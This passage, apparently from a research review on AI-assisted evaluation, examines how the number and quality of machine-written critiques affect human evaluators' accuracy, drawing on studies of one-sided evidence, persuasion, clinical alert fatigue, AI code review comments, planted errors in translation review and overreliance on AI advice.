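Every critique in a list counts against the answer, so adding one can lower the evaluator's rating or leave it unchanged, but gives the evaluator no reason to raise it. A panel of advisers is different because advisers can disagree about the answer, so a second one may support a person who doubts the first.

An invented example shows what this can do to accuracy. Suppose a critic always writes the number of critiques it is asked for, even when an answer is sound. When an answer is flawed, each critique has a 40% chance of naming the real flaw. The evaluator accepts 80% of valid critiques and only 10% of false ones, and rejects the answer after accepting any critique at all. If the critiques are independent and half the answers are flawed, the results are

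| Critiques per answer | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 64% |
| 4 | 85% | 34% | 75% |
| 8 | 98% | 57% | 70% |
| 16 | Over 99% | 81% | 59% |

As evaluators see more critiques, accuracy rises and then falls, even though they judge each critique equally well. Each false critique is another chance for a mistake, and believing just one is enough to make an evaluator reject a sound answer. If only one answer in ten is flawed, accuracy falls from the start, from 85% with one critique to 68% with four and 49% with eight. An evaluator who ignored the critiques and passed every answer would be right 90% of the time. By contrast, a majority vote among independent advisers who are each right more than half the time keeps getting more accurate as the panel grows.

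The rule in the example is harsh, and a sensible evaluator would give less weight to a small flaw than to a serious one. The added strictness also matters less when the evaluator is choosing between two answers instead of rating one. If each answer receives eight critiques, false critiques count against both, so much of the strictness cancels out. Saunders and colleagues found a benefit from eight critiques in choosing between answers, and it may not carry over to ratings of a single answer.

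Repeated critiques make the problem worse, because evaluators can mistake five critiques from one model for five independent objections. People also tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before. Saunders and colleagues tried having their model write a set of critiques at once, which they thought might produce fewer duplicates, but went back to separate critiques because the setup was simpler.

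### Knowing that evidence is one-sided

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, found that people don't allow enough for the bias in one-sided evidence, even when they know about it. Evaluators may therefore allow too little for a critic's bias, even if they remind themselves that its job is to object.

In the first experiment, 137 students read the background to six legal disputes. Some also read both sides' arguments, some read only one side's, and the rest read neither. All the students then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff. The experimenters reminded students who hadn't read both sides that the jurors had.

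Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff. Those who read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. Students who read only one side were also more confident, although their predictions were generally no more accurate and often less accurate. The bias was largest in cases where both sides had strong arguments. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the one-sided groups were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7 votes.

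Every fact in the arguments was also in the background, so the students had enough information to imagine the other side's case. An evaluator who can see the answer but reads only objections to it is in a similar position. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were predicting other people's votes, while an evaluator can check a critique against the answer. Still, the study suggests that a label such as "this critic only reports problems" would not help much by itself.

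A brief question worked better in the last experiment, where half of 149 students first rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two one-sided groups was 2.7 votes among these students and 7.1 among the rest. The students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker on average, so Brenner and colleagues concluded that people had mainly failed to think about the other side. A rating screen could similarly ask evaluators whether they expect the arguments for the answer to be weaker or stronger than the critiques.

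### When people count arguments

Persuasion researchers have varied the number of arguments more directly. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a 1984 finding by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. People who seemed to be relying on simple rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. They may have taken length as a sign of strength because they had learned from experience that good cases tend to be long.

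An account by Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which students read an editorial supporting a campus policy with three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. The researchers also varied how much the policy concerned the students personally. Among students with little at stake, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students with more at stake, nine arguments were not generally more persuasive than three.

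The same account describes a mock trial in which the prosecution and the defense each gave one, four or seven arguments. Participants found the defendant guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments and less guilty when the defense gave more. A list of critiques is like a trial with only a prosecution, so nothing offsets the effect of a longer list.

These experiments measured opinions, not accuracy. The trial result does not necessarily show a mistake, since seven good arguments are stronger evidence than one. The result for weak arguments is more worrying. Paid evaluators working through hundreds of answers may have little personal interest in most of them, and if they respond as the less involved students did, a critic could lower the rating of a sound answer just by writing more.

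### When weak arguments weaken strong ones

Adding weak arguments can also make a case less persuasive. If people judge a case by averaging its arguments instead of adding them up, a weak argument dilutes the strong ones. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) tested this in four online experiments. Participants read one strong argument for a proposal, either alone or after several others, then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

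| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With three moderate arguments | With three or four clearly weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.88 | 4.22 | – |
| Rerouting a railroad | 3.75 | – | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | – | 4.04 |
| An annual health check | 3.56 | 4.07 | 3.11 |

Each experiment had between 118 and 172 participants. In the railroad experiment, the strong argument was that the new route would save passengers 30 minutes, and the weak ones included a quieter ride. The researchers also meant the extra arguments for the cultural center to be weak, but participants rated them as moderately strong, and support rose. The health check experiment compared weak and moderately strong additions directly. Early detection of heart disease was less persuasive when paired with the offer of a free video about cholesterol than on its own, and more persuasive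 when paired with advice on diet.

Nitpicks could dilute a strong critique in the same list, as weak arguments can dilute a strong one. An evaluator who reads only that the Moon answer has swapped two astronauts might lower its rating from 6 to 3. If the list also includes the complaint about the missing landing site, the same evaluator might lower the rating only to 4, because the list as a whole looks milder. Someone who counts objections would instead go lower than 3. Extra nitpicks could therefore make one evaluator too lenient and another too strict, and the average rating might hide both errors. Dilution could help if the strong critique were convincing but wrong.

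The evidence for dilution is mixed. *"Top 10" reasons* also found that adding mildly favorable reasons to strong ones made a message less persuasive, even though the reasons were independent of each other (a smelly car, for example, has no bearing on whether cigarettes cause lung cancer). But *When Less is More*, which tested the effect in legal reasoning and arguments about AI regulation, found signs of it in one study and failed to replicate them in the next. Obermaier and Koch always put the weak arguments first and used topics that mattered little to participants, so their results may not hold for a list that starts with its most serious critique.

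## Whether a long list of critiques wears out attention

An evaluator may judge critiques well at the start of a list or a working day, and less well later. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. Doctors dismiss most of the warnings. The usual term, alert fatigue, covers two different processes.

### Overload and desensitization

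Overload occurs when a person receives more at once than they have the time or attention to sort. An overloaded evaluator skims a list of twelve critiques and misses the one that matters, but would have caught it in a list of three. Desensitization occurs when a person responds less and less to something they have met many times before. A desensitized evaluator has read thousands of critiques over several months and now skims even a list of three.

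Overload and desensitization call for different remedies. Shorter lists with fewer uninformative critiques would relieve overload, but would do little for an evaluator who no longer reads critiques properly. A designer could address desensitization by retiring old kinds of warning or changing how they look, though this would not make twelve critiques any quicker to read.

People can also respond less to warnings because they sensibly distrust a source that is usually wrong, as in the laboratory work on false alarms. To demonstrate fatigue, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time and find that they respond less to valid warnings. Most studies instead measure the share of all warnings that people act on, which is easier.

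### Reminders and drug alerts in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on records from 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centers in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, the software issued 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year, roughly three per visit, and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

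If overload was the cause, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who had more work, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts. The researchers could not judge more than a million alerts by hand, so they measured uninformative alerts by counting repeats, which were alerts that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

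| Difference between clinicians | Difference in the share of reminders accepted |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher (could be chance) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

The percentages are relative, so a 30% drop would take a clinician from accepting 20% of reminders to accepting 14%. The number of visits a clinician had made no clear difference to acceptance, but clinicians who faced more reminders at each visit accepted a smaller share. Drug alerts showed a similar pattern for repeats, but it could have been due to chance, because acceptance was so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

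To look for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If desensitization had occurred, acceptance should have started high and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and the decline was probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

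This is weak evidence against desensitization. The health centers had used the record system since 2003, so clinicians may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before any of the six arrived. They also saw few reminders compared with the number of critiques an evaluator might read. An evaluator who rated 50 answers a day, with eight critiques of each, would read 400 critiques a day and pass a typical clinician's yearly total of reminders in 11 working days.

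### How much a longer list would add

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate for each additional reminder is large enough to cancel the benefit of sending it. Suppose a clinician accepts 25% of reminders when receiving two per visit, and that rate falls by 30% with each additional reminder.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.53 |
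| 4 | 12% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.43 |

When two to four reminders appear at a visit, the clinician acts on about one reminder every two visits, regardless of the number shown. This is roughly what would happen if each visit had room for a fixed amount of extra work. An evaluator's situation differs because reading critiques is part of the job. In the small test by Saunders and colleagues, contractors who saw eight critiques instead of four listed fewer objections per critique shown, but more in total. So a falling acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that a longer list did harm.

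The calculation also assumes that a clinician who began to receive more reminders would come to act like the clinicians who already receive more. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, so they could not test this. Overrides may even lead to more reminders, because a reminder that a clinician overrides can come back at the next visit. The clinicians who override the most may therefore receive the most reminders and the most repeats.

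The result for drug alerts is another reason for caution, because clinicians who received more of them per visit accepted a much larger share of their reminders, the opposite of what we would expect if overload were the only cause. Those who received more reminders also accepted more of their drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues suspected an unmeasured difference between clinicians, such as some having more patients who take many drugs. If such a difference could raise acceptance by 91%, another could account for some or all of the 30% drop.

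The figures on repeats are more informative because they track the same alert for the same patient. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's later appearances if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians who had rejected a warning rarely changed their minds when they saw it again, and an evaluator who has dismissed a critique will probably dismiss a reworded copy too.

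### Disagreement about volume

Earlier studies disagree about whether volume matters. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Across the studies in that review, the number of alerts had no relation to the share that doctors overrode. Bryant and colleagues also found no relation in 2014. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, doctors in the Bryant study overrode 93% of 2,455 alerts. They accepted so few that a harmful effect of volume would have been hard to detect.

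The best evidence that volume does harm comes from research on public health messages, not medical records. In a randomized trial by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues also describe, health workers received messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But the trial measured memory, and an evaluator with the critiques on screen does not have to remember them.

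In another study they cite, a children's hospital stopped sending irrelevant drug interaction alerts, and the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. That share could have fallen even if pharmacists paid no more attention than before. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, and accept the same seven as before. To show that a shorter list improves attention, a researcher has to measure how people respond to the warnings that stay on it.

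There is also some evidence of desensitization. In a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard, alerts asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and about 35% after 36 weeks.

### More recent hospital evidence

Doctors describe both processes. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said that alerts took too much effort to interpret, which fits overload. Others had stopped noticing them, and one called alerts "just part of the furniture". After making a mistake, a few had stopped clicking alerts away out of habit, but they later started again.

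The interviews also show why counting overrides is a poor way to measure fatigue. Many of the doctors did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognize and dismiss at a glance, and some said that an alert they dismissed quickly had still made them think. An evaluator might likewise reject a critique but find a different flaw while rereading the paragraph it concerned. Counting only accepted critiques would miss that benefit.

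People do not always respond less as alerts become more frequent. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how the body processes them. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, while the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year. Doctors may have kept responding because the alerts were specific to the patient. But there were only a few hundred alerts a year, so most doctors may have seen too few to tire of them.

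A trial at a London hospital shows how quickly repeated alerts can build up. Chen, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, used an alert to invite doctors to enroll patients in a study of fluid restriction. A doctor who chose "Dismiss" could see the invitation again. After 20 days, worried about alert fatigue, the researchers removed one of the two events that triggered the alert, which cut the typical number of alerts per patient from 12 to six. Altogether, 216 clinicians received 1,191 invitations and enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients. On days when clinicians received an invitation, they also received a median of 28 unrelated alerts. At least half of the patients who entered the trial did so after no more than two alerts, so most later invitations achieved little.

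*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several alerts that were uninformative because of a design fault. One prompted staff to check a patient's home medications at admission, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another, about suicide risk, relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the admission diagnosis. A critic may have a similar fault, such as routinely flagging missing detail, and an average count of critiques per answer would not reveal it.

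People can also keep heeding serious warnings while ignoring many minor ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Doctors received 52,146 reminders and 68,341 warnings, so the reminders did not make them ignore every warning. However, nobody tested whether doctors would have heeded more warnings without the reminders, and the levels probably also differed in how easily a doctor could go ahead with the prescription.

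Hospital staff disagree about how many alerts to show for much the same reasons that designers of machine critics disagree about how many critiques to show. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, managers feared leaving out a needed alert more than including an unnecessary one. Clinicians said that they had lost trust in the system because of false alerts, and that they now overrode most alerts, appropriate or not.

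### When ignoring a warning is right

Overriding an alert may be a mistake or the correct response to a duplicate, a known exception or a false alarm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies in which experts had judged overrides, and the share they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. An override rate of 90% could therefore mean that doctors are ignoring serious dangers or that the software is wrong 90% of the time.

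*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction alerts in practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out most of the unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts and overrode the other 60%. Experts reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. If the same proportions held for all overrides, doctors would have wrongly overridden about 19 of every 100 alerts. The true figure may be lower, because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most.

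### Comments from AI code reviewers

AI code review is the closest comparison in practical use to showing evaluators many machine critiques. Its written comments object to specific pieces of work, and the reader can check them. The main difference is that the reader is often the code's author, who wants the change accepted, whereas an evaluator has no stake in the answer.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 AI reviewing tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and comment on proposed changes before they become part of a project. The tools had left 22,326 comments in 178 projects. The researchers compared 4,486 comments from four of the tools with 1,166 comments people wrote in the same projects over the same period. They used language models to decide whether each comment was specific enough to act on and whether the programmer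 later made the suggested change.

| Reviewer | Average comments per pull request | Comments that led to a change | Specific comments that led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai-pr-reviewer | 11 | 19.2% | 26% |
| ai-codereviewer | 7 | 6.5% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 9 | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | 1 | 0.9% | 1% |
| People | – | 60.0% | 79% |

Sun and colleagues' detailed results show that the range from 0.9% to 19.2%, and the 60% for people, are shares of all comments, including praise and vague advice, although the paper at one point calls them shares of valid comments. The last column excludes praise, vague advice and a few comments whose outcome was unclear, and the gap between people and machines remains wide.

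The tool with the most comments per pull request did best, and the tool that posted a single general comment did worst, which suggests that long lists were not the main reason for ignoring comments. Four tools are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in other ways. The most successful one attached its comments to particular lines of code and had much more detailed instructions. The averages in the second column also cover more pull requests than the rates of change do. Still, the quality and placement of comments seem to have mattered more than their number.

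Programmers were also somewhat more likely to act on an AI comment when the pull request already contained more comment text. Overload would make them less likely to act, although people may have written more on the pull requests they were already paying attention to.

One result does fit the idea, suggested by Sun and colleagues, that a large amount of automatic feedback makes programmers less willing to respond. Programmers acted on 6.8% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments in projects that ran it on every change, and on 12.8% in projects where a programmer had to request the review. But programmers who request a review presumably want one, which might explain the difference, and the 12.8% figure is based on only 86 comments.

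Experienced contributors responded least to specific AI comments. Those with more than about 1,000 earlier changes to a project acted on 3% of them, compared with 16% for those with 124 or fewer. They had probably seen more of the tool's comments, so they may have become desensitized. But they also acted on fewer comments from people (61%, compared with about 80%), so they may have made fewer mistakes or been more confident in their own code.

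Poor comments are a simpler explanation for the low rates than tired readers. The tools used old models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. When ChatGPT-CodeReview used a GPT-4 model instead of GPT-3.5, the share of its specific comments that led to a change rose from 5.5% to 16.4%. Comments from the later reviewer at OpenAI led to changes 52.7% of the time, close to the rate for people in this study.

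Many programmers had reasons for ignoring a comment. Sun and colleagues found 50 replies to AI comments that had not led to a change. In 64% of these replies, the programmer defended the existing code. In another 10%, the programmer promised to make the change later, which Sun and colleagues count as no response in their main figures. Programmers who reply are a small and atypical group, and some of those who defended their code may have been wrong. Nobody checked how many of the ignored comments identified real problems, so the study cannot show how many valid critiques programmers overlooked.

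### Noise in abandoned pull requests

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents. Projects accepted 45.2% of those reviewed only by automated tools, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The researchers then examined the comments on 98 requests that had only automated reviews and were closed without being accepted. In 60.2% of these requests, at most 30% of the comments counted as useful.

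Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that noisy comments contributed to the failures. They cannot establish this from their data, because they did not measure the comments on accepted requests, which may have been just as noisy. They also identified useful comments by searching for keywords related to problems such as crashes, security holes and slow performance, so they could have missed good advice that didn't use those keywords.

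The number of comments on a request was a poor predictor of how useful they were. Requests with mostly useful comments tended to have one to three, while those with mostly useless comments had from one to eight. Part of this pattern is due to arithmetic, since the share of useful comments on a request with only one comment must be either 0% or 100%.

### Developers' experience in 2026

Programmers who use newer tools still complain about the volume of AI comments, but few say they have stopped reading them. In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They asked only part of the sample about AI comments.

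| Problem with AI review comments | Developers who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| They missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| The author of the code did not engage with them | 45% |
| They were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many of them | 39% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |

When AI comments appeared on code they were reviewing, 89% of surveyed developers said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. The true share who ignore comments may be higher, because these answers are self-reported and only about 9% of those invited took part. More developers complained that the comments missed important issues than that there were too many, so shortening the list might reduce one common complaint but worsen another.

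The developers were tired, but not necessarily because of critiques. Of those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% found code review more draining and 53% had less patience and focus for it. AI was writing so much code that they had more to review and larger changes to read. Those who saw AI comments more often had slightly more trouble keeping up, but this could have been chance. Evaluators could also tire from rating too many long answers, and shortening the lists of critiques would then give only limited relief.

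Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, and one described a distrust of the company's review bot that lasted after its cause was gone. The first versions were "super noisy", the developer said, "and so people are going to ignore it". If evaluators react in the same way, they may keep ignoring a critic's valid critiques even after its designers have fixed an early problem with false alarms.

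## Whether evaluators can tell valid critiques from false ones

The case for showing evaluators many critiques depends on them rejecting most of the bad ones, and the case for showing few is that they often don't. In the invented example with eight critiques per answer, evaluators who accepted 10% of false critiques would reject 57% of sound answers. That share would be 15% if they accepted 2% of false critiques and 90% if they accepted 25%.

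The acceptance rate for false critiques means little without the rate for valid ones, because an evaluator who ignores every critique accepts no false ones either. Let *p* be the share of critiques that are valid, *V* the share of valid critiques that the evaluator accepts and *W* the share of false ones. Then

share of accepted critiques that are valid = *pV* / [*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*]

Suppose half the critiques are valid. If an evaluator accepts 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the false ones, 80% of the accepted critiques will be valid. If the evaluator accepts valid and false critiques at the same rate, only half of the accepted critiques will be valid, the same share as before the evaluator read them.

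The main critique experiments don't report both how often evaluators accept valid critiques and how often they accept false ones. Saunders and colleagues found that the share of valid critiques in contractors' lists hardly changed when they had a critic model's help. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers removed some but not all of the nonexistent bugs CriticGPT reported. Neither result shows what fraction of the false critiques people believed.

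### False marks planted in translation reviews

The closest thing to a direct test is a machine translation study, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025). It studied professional translators who rate translations for Google by marking each error and labeling it by type and as major or minor. In re-annotation, the translator starts with marks that a person or program has already made, and can keep, change, delete or add to them. Each mark is a minimal critique that gives the location and type of a supposed flaw but no argument.

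The researchers added a false error mark to every segment of one document in each of two language pairs. They placed each false mark on a word or two where none of three earlier raters had found an error, and labeled it a major error of a randomly chosen type. To make the false marks less obvious, they mixed them with the real marks of the rater who had found the most errors.

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
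|---|---|---|
| Planted marks deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Planted marks changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Planted marks kept as they were | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| Another translator's marks kept as they were | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| A program's marks kept as they were | 48.0% | 47.5% |

Riley and colleagues had expected translators to keep almost none of the planted marks. Translators kept more than that, and a few people account for much of the difference. The median translator kept 8.8% in the Chinese–English group and 13.5% in the English–German group, while one English–German translator kept 78.8%.

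These rates are probably low estimates for written critiques. A random complaint about a random word is easier to dismiss than a critic's own mistake, which comes with a reason and tends to fall where a reader might already have doubts. On the other hand, some planted marks may have landed on real errors. Translators who rechecked their own work added 30% to 41% more marks, so the first round had missed some errors.

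The program's marks still helped, even though translators filtered out false ones imperfectly. Translators who started from the marks took slightly less time than those who started from nothing, and they agreed more closely with ratings produced by two rounds of human work. They also added roughly two marks of their own for each one the program had made, so they were not assuming that unmarked passages were free of errors. But agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, since nobody had a list of the true errors.

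Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, deliberately used an AI that marks too many errors, reasoning that deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error. Translators who used the AI finished with 1.63 marks per segment, compared with 0.45 for those who worked without it, and gave the translations an average score of 76.7 out of 100 instead of 81.8. As with the lower ratings in the Saunders study, either better error detection or greater strictness could explain the difference.

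Zouhar and colleagues also corrupted some translations and left the corrupted parts unmarked. Translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in documents just before such a failure and 73% in documents just after it. The AI's misses seem to have made translators doubt its marks, whereas in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, an aid's misses did not make people doubt its alarms. The researchers did not separate valid marks from false ones, so the translators may have become more careful or merely more suspicious.

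### Wrong advice on an easy task

People sometimes follow a machine's mistake even when they can see the right answer for themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which 616 people looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease. They were given a simple rule, such as that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased. An AI labeled 60 images and got ten wrong, always the ones with the same 60–40 split between the colors.

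| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors on the images the AI mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | Nothing about mistakes | 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | Nothing about mistakes | 35% |
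| 3 | The same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

The last row shows how easy the images were. People in the third experiment got about a third of the same images wrong when they could see the AI's labels.

Warnings helped in the first two experiments. In the first, the group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group in the second half of the assisted trials, though not significantly better than the group that read "80% correct". The third experiment repeated the second with an extra control group, and the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. It may have had some effect after the AI was switched off, when only the people who had not seen the warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI help.

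Not knowing the AI's error rate does not explain the mistakes. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet it followed the most bad advice. Evaluators may likewise know that a fifth of a critic's objections are false and still not consider whether the one they are reading is false.

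The closest match to a false critique is a false positive, which is a report of disease in a healthy sample. People followed false positives somewhat more often than false negatives in the second and third experiments. Neither result was significant, but the one in the third experiment came close, so a small difference remains possible.

### When checking takes knowledge

How well people catch a wrong suggestion depends heavily on what the check involves. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants checked greenhouse gas figures that they thought an AI had extracted. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves, which let them control the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typing error and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom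 of the screen. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A lack of knowledge can therefore make people reject valid critiques as well as believe false ones.

The researchers varied the pay, the work needed to correct the AI, and whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Everyone then judged the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably better at catching later ones. The bonus did not help either, but it was only £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, so it may have been too small to matter. When people had to enter the right figure to correct the AI, they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. This requirement mainly made them less strict and had little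 effect on their accuracy.

The best predictor of who caught the errors was attitude toward AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. People with a less favorable view accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. But they also rejected more of the correct ones, and rejecting suggestions was the better default on this test. Four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected all of them without looking would have been right 57% of the time. People skeptical of AI might do worse than others when most of a critic's objections are valid.

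### Hard questions and lay raters

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions about science, long stories, facts to look up and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The main comparison uses 122 questions.

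| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with the two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 17.4 | 5.3 (could be chance) |
| People who adopted the AI's suggestion | 77% | 61% |

On average, people did no worse with a wrong AI than they did alone. Xu and colleagues interpreted the uneven gains as overreliance, but the table does not show overreliance in the sense of doing worse than unaided. A wrong suggestion also offers less to gain from, however the reader uses it, and the margins of error around the two gains overlap.

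The last row is better evidence that people filter suggestions poorly, since they adopted wrong ones almost as readily as right ones. It slightly overstates the problem, as some people who adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong still answered correctly, presumably because the AI's second choice was right.

The averages don't show that people sometimes accepted wrong suggestions and sometimes failed to use correct ones. Across the larger set of 191 low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues found 18 on which most people answered correctly although both suggestions were wrong, and 15 on which wrong suggestions misled a majority that had been right without help. On another 20, most people did not adopt a correct suggestion. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving readers of a long story one claim to look for. They did the most harm on subjective questions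 and on tedious ones, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where copying the suggestion saved a lot of work.

More time to check does not necessarily help. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The 106 participants, all freelancers, answered questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They rated their confidence before seeing its answer, after seeing it and again after about 20 minutes of research. Their confidence in the model's answer rose less when it was wrong than when it was right. They finished with 73% to 74% of the questions correct, and would have scored 75% by copying the model.

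If people interpret evidence correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in a wrong answer. Comments from the participants suggest why it did not. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Finding no contradiction is weak support for an answer when the searcher might not recognize one. However, only 12 of the questions had wrong answers, and the easily found sources on those questions may have been misleading.

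Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model, but did no better than the other half. Specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

An evaluator who researches a false critique could be misled in the same way. Suppose a critic wrongly claims that a contract clause in an answer is unenforceable. The evaluator finds several pages about unenforceable clauses, none showing that this one is valid, and accepts the claim with more confidence than before.

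### Experts and novices

Two of these studies allow a rough comparison of professionals with lay raters. For the translators, the table below counts a mark as accepted if they kept or changed it and uses another translator's marks in place of known valid ones. The last column applies the formula above to a list where half the items are valid.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Valid share after filtering |
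|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, Chinese–English | 75% | 18% | 81% |
| Translators, English–German | 79% | 29% | 73% |
| Lay raters in the Xu study | 77% | 61% | 56% |

The translators accepted correct suggestions about as often as the lay raters but were much better at rejecting wrong ones. Expertise is only one possible reason, because the tasks also differed. The translators were rejecting random marks in work they do regularly, while the lay raters faced questions chosen because they were difficult for the AI.

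None of these studies showed the same false critiques to both experts and novices. Recchia and colleagues checked whether medical, legal or language experience predicted better judgments and found no significant effect, but they recorded experience only as present or absent. Experience in a field may matter less than knowledge of the particular thing in dispute. The OpenAI engineers who struggled to judge comments on unfamiliar code were experts by ordinary standards. Professionals also differ widely, and one translator kept 78.8% of the planted marks.

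### Advice and criticism

Except for the translation studies, these experiments tested advice about what the answer is, and people may handle criticism of an answer differently. Someone who rejects advice has to find another answer, while rejecting a critique only requires seeing that the passage it names is sound, which can take seconds if the critique is specific. A vague critique, such as that an answer is incomplete, is harder to dismiss because it could be made of nearly any answer and no single fact refutes it.

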